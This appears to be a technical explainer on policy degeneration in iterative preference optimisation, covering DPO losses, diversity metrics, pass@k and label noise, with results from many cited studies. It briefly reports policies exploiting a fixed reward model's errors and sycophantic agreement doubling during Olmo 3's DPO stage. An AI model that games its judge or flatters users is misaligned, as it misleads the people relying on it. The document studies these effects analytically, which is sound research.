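# Policy degeneration in iterative preference optimisation: symptoms, causes and mitigation

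## How iterative preference optimisation works

Iterative preference optimisation trains a language model in repeated passes on comparisons between answers. In each pass, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the better ones, and training updates the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. The updated model then writes the answers for the next pass. The method is part of post-training, which turns a network that only continues text into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training comes later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older form of preference training, developers use human comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

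The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Each pass through the loop is a round. Early rounds usually improve the policy, but later ones can make it worse, wordier or less varied. This decline is called degeneration.

### One prompt through a round

The prompt can be a maths problem: Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May; how many does she sell altogether? The answer is 72. The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on this collection.

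The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, with enough randomness in the sampling that the solutions differed. A script marked a solution correct if its final number matched the answer key. The researchers then drew ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution labelled as chosen and an incorrect one labelled as rejected. Problems that the model always solved yielded no pairs, so the researchers dropped them. Training on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 preference pairs produced a new model, which wrote 30 new solutions to each of the same problems.

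Most requests have no answer key. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes the usual method for these requests. Developers first fit a preference model to existing comparisons. The policy then generates several answers per prompt, the preference model ranks them, and the best and worst form the pair.

### From comparisons to a loss

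The mathematics starts from an assumption about how comparisons come out. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each answer y to a prompt x a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. With a lead of 3, the better answer has a probability of 0.95, but with a lead of 0.2 it has only 0.55. When scores are close, a single comparison is therefore little better than chance at identifying the better answer.

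A policy that chased reward without restraint could drift into whatever odd text the scores happened to favour. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model, often the model as it stood before the update:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets the price of departing, and a larger β holds the policy closer. This objective has an exact solution:

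$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that is exponential in its reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one, but it is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO. They solved the equation for the reward, which gives β log(π/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). The second part depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The first part is the implicit reward: β times the log of an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Putting implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss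 for a pair with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising this loss needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, which explains much of DPO's popularity.

Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards when β = 0.1 become 0.069 and −0.069, a gap of 0.139. The sigmoid σ of that gap gives an implied preference of only 53.5 per cent, although the odds between the two answers have shifted fourfold, and the loss falls to 0.626. An implied preference of 90 per cent would require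 the odds to shift by a factor of 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion. Spread over 200 tokens, the word fragments in which models write, that is only about 12 per cent per token.

The loss depends only on the gap. If the chosen answer had fallen to half its reference probability and the rejected one to an eighth of its own, the loss would still be 0.626. The loss never reaches zero, and with a hard label, which records only the winner, a wider gap always lowers it a little more.

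Azar and colleagues devised Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) partly out of the concern, described in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), that DPO may converge to deterministic answers. IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared distance between the gap in log-ratios and a fixed, finite target. This loss penalises a gap that overshoots the target as much as one that falls equally short, and the target is the same for every pair, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out.

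### Choices inside the loop

The most important decision is probably who or what judges the answers. In early iterative RLHF, people supplied fresh comparisons every round, and developers retrained the reward model on them. A fixed reward model costs far less, but its errors remain, and the policy can learn to exploit them over successive rounds. An answer key has few errors to exploit, but it exists only for questions with checkable answers. In a self-rewarding loop, the policy grades its own answers, so every update also changes the judge.

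The reference model can be the first model or the latest. Pang and colleagues used the latest, which *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) treats as the general framework. The penalty then limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. The paper's formulas imply that if every round optimised the same reward perfectly, three rounds at β = 0.1 would end where one round at β = 0.033 ends. Kakao kept the reference fixed for the models in *Kanana* (2025) because updating it had made answers undesirably longer.

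Each round of training can use only the new preference pairs or include older ones. Pang and colleagues used only the current round's pairs and thought that keeping earlier ones might have helped, while other groups mix new pairs with the original dataset. Prompts can also be reused or changed between rounds. Pang and colleagues used the same set throughout, whereas iterative DPO typically gives each round its own share of the prompts.

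A round can also continue from the previous round's weights, as Pang's did, or restart from the first model and train it on the new pairs. Restarting removes any harm the last update did to the weights, but the restarted model still trains on answers that the harmed model wrote.

Preference training can be offline, iterative or fully online, depending on how often the preference pairs are replaced. Offline training uses one fixed set of pairs, often with answers written by other models. Iterative training replaces the set at the start of each round, and a round lasts hundreds or thousands of updates. Fully online training draws new pairs from the current policy for every update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues against fixed data because the policy's text comes to look nothing like the text in the pairs as training proceeds, so the loss is computed on an irrelevant distribution.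 *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), classes plain DPO as offline and iterative DPO as on-policy, meaning that it learns from the answers of the current policy or a recent version of it.

### Why practitioners iterate

Pang and colleagues' experiment with the clip problem is a good historical example of the gains. They ran four rounds on GSM8K and three each on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

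| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |

Current models score far higher, but the pattern of gains across rounds is still of interest. A second round raised accuracy more than extra data did. On GSM8K, one round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8 per cent, against 78.0 for two rounds. But the gains faded quickly, from 17.5 points in the first round to half a point in the fourth. The prompts never changed, and the model was running out of mistakes to learn from. On ARC, the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 to 5,000, even though the researchers had made the sampling more random in the last round to provoke errors.

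These conditions were favourable because an answer key is hard to game and, on GSM8K, the team picked each round's best checkpoint using held-out problems, which screens out some kinds of decline. The team also added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution. With plain DPO, which lacks this term, the first round reached only 61.8 per cent on GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that fresh answers fully explain such gains. They trained small models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters with offline and iterative DPO, starting both methods from the same comparisons. Three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes. This is puzzling because the judge used in iterative DPO learned from those comparisons and cannot contain more information than they do. The researchers attribute a substantial part of the gap to the separate judge, which estimated the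 true preference probabilities better than DPO's implicit reward did. They then used the judge's probabilities in offline training as soft labels, which give the probability that an answer is better instead of naming a winner. Performance was comparable to iterative DPO, and training took about 42 per cent less time.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (NVIDIA, 2025) supports the same conclusion. A 70-billion-parameter policy improved over three rounds with a 340-billion-parameter reward model as judge, but online training barely improved on SFT when the judge had learned only from the preference dataset. However, the large reward model also supplied the evaluation scores, so the three-round result could hardly show whether the policy had merely learned to score well with that model.

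### How many rounds developers run today

Open technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe few separate rounds. In the clearest case, NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), two rounds of reward-aware preference optimisation raised the 49-billion-parameter Super model's score on Arena Hard, a test of chat quality, from 69.1 to 88.1. This method is a relative of DPO that also takes account of how far apart the judge's scores are. Scores improved on every other benchmark the team used except one for instruction following. For the larger Ultra model, the team switched to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's score with the average of its group. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain the internal features of other networks, also uses two rounds. The first-round model writes the answers for the second round and serves as its reference model.

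*Olmo 3* (2025) trained its reasoning model offline, in one pass over pairs in which a strong outside model had written the chosen answer and a much weaker one the rejected answer. It found early stopping important even within that single pass. *Ministral 3* (2026) trained fully online, sampling two answers per prompt from the current policy and weighting each by its estimated probability of winning. It reports a significant improvement over offline training and highlights the online version's use in suppressing answers that never end, since an answer caught in a loop automatically loses.

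*Apertus 1.5* (2026), from the Swiss AI Initiative, reports online and offline DPO runs from the same SFT checkpoint of its 8-billion-parameter model. Online DPO raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 80.2 to 86.1, while offline DPO left it nearly unchanged at 80.0. On the 70-billion-parameter model, online training alone produced short, brittle answers, so the team had to run an offline stage first.

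| Model | Report | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Kanana | February 2025 | offline DPO, then online DPO |
| Llama-Nemotron Nano | May 2025 | two offline rounds, up to 400 updates each |
| Llama-Nemotron Super | May 2025 | two online rounds, 500 updates each |
| Olmo 3 Think | December 2025 | one offline epoch |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | January 2026 | one online stage |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | October 2026 | one online epoch, 948 updates |
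| Apertus 1.5 70B | October 2026 | one offline epoch, then one online epoch of 474 updates |

None of these reports gives a count of more than two rounds, and closed laboratories may work differently. The number of named rounds is a poor guide to how much feedback a policy has received, so a low count does not mean that models now learn less from their own output. Training has partly shifted from a handful of large rounds to hundreds of tiny ones. The smaller Apertus model, for example, trained on its own freshly judged answers 948 times in a single online epoch.

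### What counts as degeneration

Degeneration is a loss of quality or diversity that appears or grows over successive rounds. Detecting it requires comparing later rounds with earlier ones in the same run or, in online training, later updates with earlier ones. A plateau, such as the one on GSM8K, is not degeneration.

A single round of preference training can also do harm. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user to please) in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled during its single DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Pang and colleagues' model scored 16.8 per cent on MATH after fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, and one round of plain DPO from there lowered its score to 10.5 per cent. Neither case involved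 iteration, so the cause must lie in the pairs, the loss or the settings of that one update. Such a fault may still matter for degeneration, because in an iterative run the faulty policy generates the next round's answers. Further rounds are needed to determine whether the fault then grows, stays level or shrinks.

Theory offers some reason to expect both early gains and later problems. He et al. prove an upper bound on how far iterative DPO can end up from the best possible policy. The bound is the sum of two terms. One shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds. The other reflects the finite number of comparisons in each round and grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. This bound doesn't prove that any actual policy gets worse. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) comes closer to proving that. In its analysis of repeated IPO and DPO, careless choices of sampling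 and reference model can make the policy oscillate or cause entropy collapse, where nearly all probability concentrates on one or a few answers. The same analysis identifies settings that keep the policy stable.

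## Signs of degeneration and how they are measured

A declining policy may answer fewer questions correctly, give less varied answers or write worse text. These symptoms do not always occur together, and accuracy often rises while variety falls. Each symptom therefore needs its own measure, and every measure has a weakness.

| Symptom | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that fall after early gains | Accuracy or win rate on a fixed test, round by round | Does not identify the cause |
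| Concentrated probability | Entropy | May track wording and miss content |
| Fewer distinct answers | Distinct n-grams, embedding distance, Vendi score | Each captures one kind of variety |
| Fewer problems solved in many tries | pass@k compared with pass@1 | Ignores variety among correct answers |
| Repetition or broken text | Share of repeated word sequences, coherence ratings | Task scores may not register it |
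| Longer answers | Mean length | Some tasks need longer answers |
| Rankings that flip between rounds | Share of fixed answer pairs whose order reverses | Near-ties flip by chance |

The probability of chosen answers often falls during training along with that of rejected answers, but the DPO loss allows this, and the fall by itself is not a symptom of degeneration.

### Scores that rise and then fall

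The clearest sign is a test score that peaks and then drops. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports that the length-controlled win rate of ordinary iterative DPO peaked at 28.7 per cent in the second round and fell to 23.4 per cent in the third. This win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins against another model, here GPT-4.1-nano, adjusted for answer length.

A drop in performance can have several causes. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite formal proofs, reports that most gains came in the first two or three preference rounds, after which results levelled off or got worse. It attributes this to saturation rather than instability: the model had already learned the common, high-yield rewrites, so later rounds concentrated on narrower or noisier examples. One of its three quality measures peaked in round two and the others in round three, so no round was best on all three.

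Average scores can also hide a policy that swings back and forth. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* predicts this oscillation, which would show up in a fixed set of answer pairs. The policy would give answer A a higher probability than B after one round, a lower one after the next, and then a higher one again. A single reversal between two nearly equal answers is only weak evidence of oscillation.

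### Entropy and variety

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over answers y to a prompt x. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, uses the standard definition:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and log m when m answers are equally likely. The survey describes a pattern in which early accuracy gains reduce entropy, and the resulting collapse then prevents further gains. Preference training can stall this way because samples that are all alike yield no usable pairs.

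The sum runs over every possible answer, so researchers usually track the entropy of the next token instead. This can miss a loss of variety in the content of the answers. *REI* (2026) tracked six diversity signals over 50 steps of training models to generate ideas. Token entropy did not distinguish the training methods, even as the ideas drifted towards one category.

Other measures compare sampled texts directly. Distinct n-grams is the number of different word sequences of length n divided by the total number of such sequences. Longer texts repeat more sequences by chance, so a variant called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for length. Embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, and the distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between vectors. It is near zero when all the answers mean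 nearly the same thing.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used EAD, embedding distance and two other measures of diversity. One uses a classifier to judge whether answers imply or contradict each other. The other, the Vendi score, converts the similarities between answers into an effective number of different answers. For 16 samples, it ranges from 1 if all are identical to 16 if all are unrelated.

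### One try and many tries

For tasks with checkable answers, pass@1 is the chance that one sample is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the formula for a problem that the model solves with probability p, which one then averages over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The true p is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that inserting an estimate of it gives results that are too low. The usual estimator takes n samples, of which c are correct, and calculates the chance that k of them drawn without replacement include a correct one:

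$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct samples out of 16 and k = 8, it gives 96 per cent, whereas the simple formula gives 90.

Pass@1 can rise while diversity falls. In a hypothetical test of ten problems, each problem has one right and one wrong final answer. An early policy solves each problem 40 per cent of the time. A later policy almost always gives the right answer on six problems and the wrong answer on the other four, so its pass@1 is about 60 per cent.

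| | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving each problem | 0.40 on all ten | 0.95 on six, 0.02 on four |
| pass@1 | 40.0% | 57.8% |
| pass@8 | 98.3% | 66.0% |
| Mean entropy of the final answer | 0.67 | 0.16 |

A developer who looked only at pass@1 would see a gain of almost 18 points and miss that the share of problems on which all eight tries fail had risen from fewer than 2 per cent to about a third. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where longer training pushed the success rates of individual problems towards 0 or 100 per cent.

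The pattern is not universal. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, and found that pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose. Where they fell, pass@1 tended to fall too. This is good evidence against a general loss of coverage, but it does not show whether the correct answers became more alike, because a policy that writes the same correct solution 16 times has the same pass@16 as one that finds 16 different correct solutions. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), entropy and answer diversity moved in opposite directions under two training methods, while pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K did not differ beyond noise.

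*INFUSER* (2026) excludes multiple-choice tests from its pass@k curves because guessing inflates the scores. With five options, eight random guesses include the right answer 83 per cent of the time.

### Repetition that the reward does not catch

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, offer a striking example of rising scores and worsening text. They trained a model to reconstruct a short passage from the internal activations of another network that had read it. A judge scored how well each reconstruction supported questions about the passage's gist and details, and up to six rounds of DPO followed. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

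| | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist score | 0.415 | 0.480 | 0.593 |
| Detail score | 0.500 | 0.541 | 0.624 |
| Outputs with at least half their four-word sequences repeated | 0.6% | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| Mean length in words | 27 | 43 | 49 |

With Mistral Small 24B, the share of repetitive outputs reached 55.5 per cent. Nothing in the reward discouraged repetition. Its only rule-based part compared the set of names and numbers in the reconstruction with the set in the original, so repeating a name did not affect that part of the reward. The policy recovered more information, but in text that few people would want to read, so whether it degenerated depends on its use.

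Perplexity, a common check on fluency, can miss repetition. It measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and once a phrase has repeated a few times, the model can easily predict the next repetition. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) also calculated perplexity on short blocks of text without the preceding context, so that earlier repetitions could not make later ones look fluent.

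### *Progress or Regress?*

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) made an early attempt to examine what else changes as accuracy rises. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on four tasks: five-option commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA), GSM8K, MATH and short Python programs (MBPP).

Every run began with supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions. In each later round, the model wrote 50 answers per problem and the researchers checked them against the known results. Iterative SFT trained the model on its own correct answers, iterative DPO trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and iterative SFT-DPO alternated between the two.

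All three schemes raised accuracy, which the researchers measured on each model's single most likely answer. The best GSM8K accuracy reached in any round, in per cent, was:

| Model | After first fine-tuning | Iterative SFT | Iterative DPO | Iterative SFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6 | 53.9 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.0 | 73.3 |

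Gains on MATH and MBPP were generally smaller, and accuracy tended to level off or fall after four or five rounds. The schemes with DPO did best where the initial model already got more than half of its samples right. Below that level, iterative SFT usually did better, though Mistral on MATH was an exception.

For Mistral, Wu and colleagues then took the problems that a later-round model solved and the first-round model had missed, and let the first-round model try each one up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that the later rounds mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce. The result for CommonsenseQA is weak evidence because guessing alone would succeed within 64 tries, but guessing cannot explain the results on the other three tasks.

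Diversity fell under all three schemes, among both correct and incorrect answers. The decline appeared in distinct n-grams, embedding distance and the share of distinct equations in mathematical solutions. Iterative DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than iterative SFT did.

The schemes differed more sharply when models trained on GSM8K were tested on the algebra problems in MATH. Iterative SFT and iterative SFT-DPO significantly harmed accuracy, while iterative DPO improved it. This result is evidence against treating iterative preference training as uniformly harmful, but the loss may not be the only cause of the difference. For Mistral, each supervised step used three passes over the data and a learning rate ten times that of a DPO step, so the supervised steps may have done more damage because they changed the model more.

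The researchers were less optimistic about the DPO result because the gap between easy and hard problems widened under all three schemes. They measured this gap as:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

They concluded that DPO's improvement came from easier problems, while performance on harder ones got worse. The ratio cannot establish that decline on harder problems. If accuracy rose from 40 to 50 per cent on the easiest problems and stayed at 10 per cent on the hardest, the ratio would still grow from 0.75 to 0.80.

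In a larger test with Llama 2 70B, using only iterative SFT-DPO on GSM8K, accuracy again declined after the fourth round and diversity again fell. But transfer to MATH improved, whereas the same scheme had worsened it for Mistral.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity

These schemes all started from a fine-tuned model, so they cannot show how much variety the first fine-tuning had removed. Karouzos and colleagues could measure this because the developers of Olmo 3 released the model after every stage of post-training. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. Each version wrote 16 answers per prompt.

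Two branches went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Think branch, which reasons in writing before it answers, learned from the reasoning of two teacher models. The Instruct branch, which answers directly, learned from more varied sources. A third branch, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table shows the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

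| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

DPO thus accounts for about a third of the diversity lost in Instruct, but only about a sixteenth of that lost in Think. Karouzos and colleagues think that Think had little diversity left by the time DPO began. The comparison is imperfect because the branches also used different preference pairs and Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model.

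The averages hide large differences between tasks. In Instruct, DPO removed 63 per cent of the base model's diversity when predicting the output of code and 53 per cent when summarising news articles, but only 2 per cent on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests. On GSM8K, DPO added 21 per cent, and reinforcement learning then removed 37 per cent.

Measures of wording alone would not have shown the decline. On story prompts, Think's EAD score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as its wording became more varied, but embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 as the stories became more similar in content. Sampling settings do not explain this fall, because lowering the base model's temperature to the level used in the tests cut its embedding distance by only 11 per cent.

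### When less variety is a fault

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, and this loss of variety is harmless. To separate it from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on six tasks, both among all answers and among correct ones only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10 per cent of the decline in distance remained among correct answers, so almost all of it came from removing errors. The share that remained among correct answers was 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics and 83 per cent on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

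The DPO stage of Instruct made the model worse on geometry problems from MATH but better on GSM8K. On the geometry problems, accuracy fell from 26.5 to 23.0 per cent, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries (pass@16) fell from 61.0 to 54.9 per cent. Correct answers also became less varied, with the embedding distance among them dropping from 0.140 to 0.082. Later reinforcement learning more than restored accuracy and pass@16. On GSM8K, the DPO stage raised accuracy from 73 to 77 per cent and made correct answers more varied.

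More variety is not always an improvement. When Think was made to answer without reasoning first, embedding distance on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, almost the base model's level. This is a clear exception to the study's general conclusion that removing the reasoning does not restore diversity. But the summaries' win rate against human-written references also fell, from 38 to 13 per cent, so bad writing may account for much of the new variety.

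How much real narrowing matters depends on how people use the model. Majority voting, which picks the most common of several answers, raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent. It raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points because Think's answers were nearly identical. Think was still far more accurate, so a user who wants one answer loses nothing. Narrowing matters more in story writing. Both branches beat the base model in over 97 per cent of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The comparisons don't measure this loss of variety because each one uses only a single story from each model.

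Models trained only to maximise reward suffer what Korbak (2024) calls distribution collapse, and even a perfect judge would not prevent it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* explains that the best policy under that objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. Korbak cites earlier studies that observed such degeneration in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. Fluency and diversity fell, which researchers can detect through perplexity, entropy and the frequency of repetition.

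The KL penalty changes which policy is optimal. Suppose that two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1.00 and 1.01. Pure reward maximisation gives the second answer all the probability. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives it only 52.5 per cent, so the policy still produces both answers. Korbak argues that this penalty, more than the reward maximisation, accounts for the success of the usual method.

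### Isolating the effect of repeated rounds

Olmo 3 had only one DPO stage, so its performance losses at that stage are not evidence of what repeating DPO does. Even when performance declines from one round to the next, the cause could be the added data and updates rather than the repetition. To separate these, researchers need to compare the repeated rounds with a single round that uses as many pairs and updates as all of them combined. Pang and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training one round on twice the data. The test must stay the same throughout, and its judge should differ from the one used in training.

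Reused data can make a decline over training rounds hard to interpret. *POET* (2025) used rounds of DPO to train models that rewrite prompts for image generators. Average win rates improved for six rounds and then declined. Each round used 10,000 examples from a set of about 60,000, so the decline began when training started to repeat data. The decline could equally be due to overfitting to old examples or to the number of rounds. A seventh round with fresh data would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

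Roe and colleagues came closer to isolating repetition. They first gave a small Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In each later cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. One version continued training from the latest weights, while another restarted from the original weights each time, so only the generated data carried over.

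The traits reliably grew stronger over the cycles with continued training, sometimes to an extreme, but mostly did not with restarts. The only restarted setting in which they grew combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and there the increase stopped after the second cycle. Accumulated weight changes therefore seem to matter more than training on the model's own text as such.

This experiment also shows why the symptoms need separate measures. The number of continuations the model found plausible initially rose as the traits strengthened, and fell only in runs where coherence broke down. In one run, coherence ratings dropped only a little, while average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle. However, the experiment used no judge of quality, because the latest model's answer was always preferred. The results show how a consistent preference can build up over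 rounds, but not how often ordinary judges supply one.

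## How uncertain judgements become overconfident labels

In Roe and colleagues' experiment, the latest model's answer always won. An ordinary judge can accidentally produce an equally one-sided signal. A reward model may score answer A only slightly above answer B, but the preference dataset usually records only that A won. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), for example, represents the feedback on a pair as either 0 or 1. Such a hard label is overconfident when the two answers nearly tie, and the DPO loss does not reflect the judge's uncertainty.

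### One near-tie, two kinds of label

Suppose that A is better than B with probability p = 0.55. The margin m measures how far training has shifted the policy towards A and away from B, compared with the reference model:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}$$

With a soft label of p, the DPO loss and its slope are:

$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad L'(m) = \beta\big(\sigma(\beta m) - p\big)$$

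The slope is zero when the policy's implied preference, σ(βm), equals p. The loss is therefore smallest at:

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\beta}$$

For p = 0.55 and β = 0.1, this margin is 2.0 nats (natural-log units). If the reference model produced A and B equally often, the trained policy would produce A about 7.4 times as often as B, which is a large but finite shift for a near-tie.

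A hard label sets p to 1, so the slope becomes −β(1 − σ(βm)). This is negative at every margin, so widening the margin always lowers the loss and no finite margin minimises it. The table compares the hard-label loss with the average loss over many comparisons in which A wins 55 per cent of the time.

| Margin in nats | Implied preference for A | Loss with "A wins" | Average loss if A wins 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
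| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.598 | 0.688 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.763 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.127 | 1.027 |
| 40 | 98% | 0.018 | 1.818 |

At 20 nats, the policy is worse calibrated against the true probability than it was before training, even though the hard-label loss has fallen by more than four fifths.

*Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) explains that a Bradley-Terry probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite reward gap. The reward is then undefined, and the KL penalty has no effect at any value of β. IPO avoids this by using a finite target of 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1.

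Real DPO runs stop at a finite margin, whose size depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the other pairs that affect the same weights. The pull towards a larger margin also weakens as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, it falls to a fifth of its initial strength once the margin reaches 22 nats. But if the next round uses the updated policy as its reference model, the margin restarts at zero and the pull returns to its initial strength. This may be one reason why, as *TPMM-DPO* describes, errors from noisy labels accumulate when the reference model changes every round.

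### Noisy judges and consistent judges

An overconfident label can come from a single noisy observation or from a judge that always picks the response it rates higher. The resulting labels look identical on one pair of responses but differ greatly across a dataset.

If a person judges 1,000 pairs once each, the longer answer is better with probability 0.55, and the person is right on average, about 550 labels will favour the longer answer and 450 the shorter one. Each label is overconfident, but together they reflect the right probability. If a policy learns one general rule about length, the labels pull it in both directions and it settles near 2 nats. The danger is that the policy instead memorises the outcome of each pair, though memorising becomes harder with more comparisons.

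If a reward model scores the longer answer slightly higher every time, 1,000 comparisons produce 1,000 labels in favour of the longer answer. The average label is then 1 instead of 0.55. Repeating the comparisons gives the same result, so more data strengthens the error. Iterative DPO usually uses this kind of judge. Choosing the best and worst of several answers avoids many near-ties, but it probably helps less as the policy's answers become more alike.

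Zhang and colleagues tested how label noise affects iterative DPO by reversing a share of the labels in the original comparisons. Offline DPO trained directly on the resulting data, while iterative DPO used a judge trained on it. The figures are win rates in per cent, averaged over comparisons with the SFT model's answers and with the dataset's chosen answers.

| Labels reversed | Offline DPO | Iterative, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
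|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 40.9 | 44.2 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |

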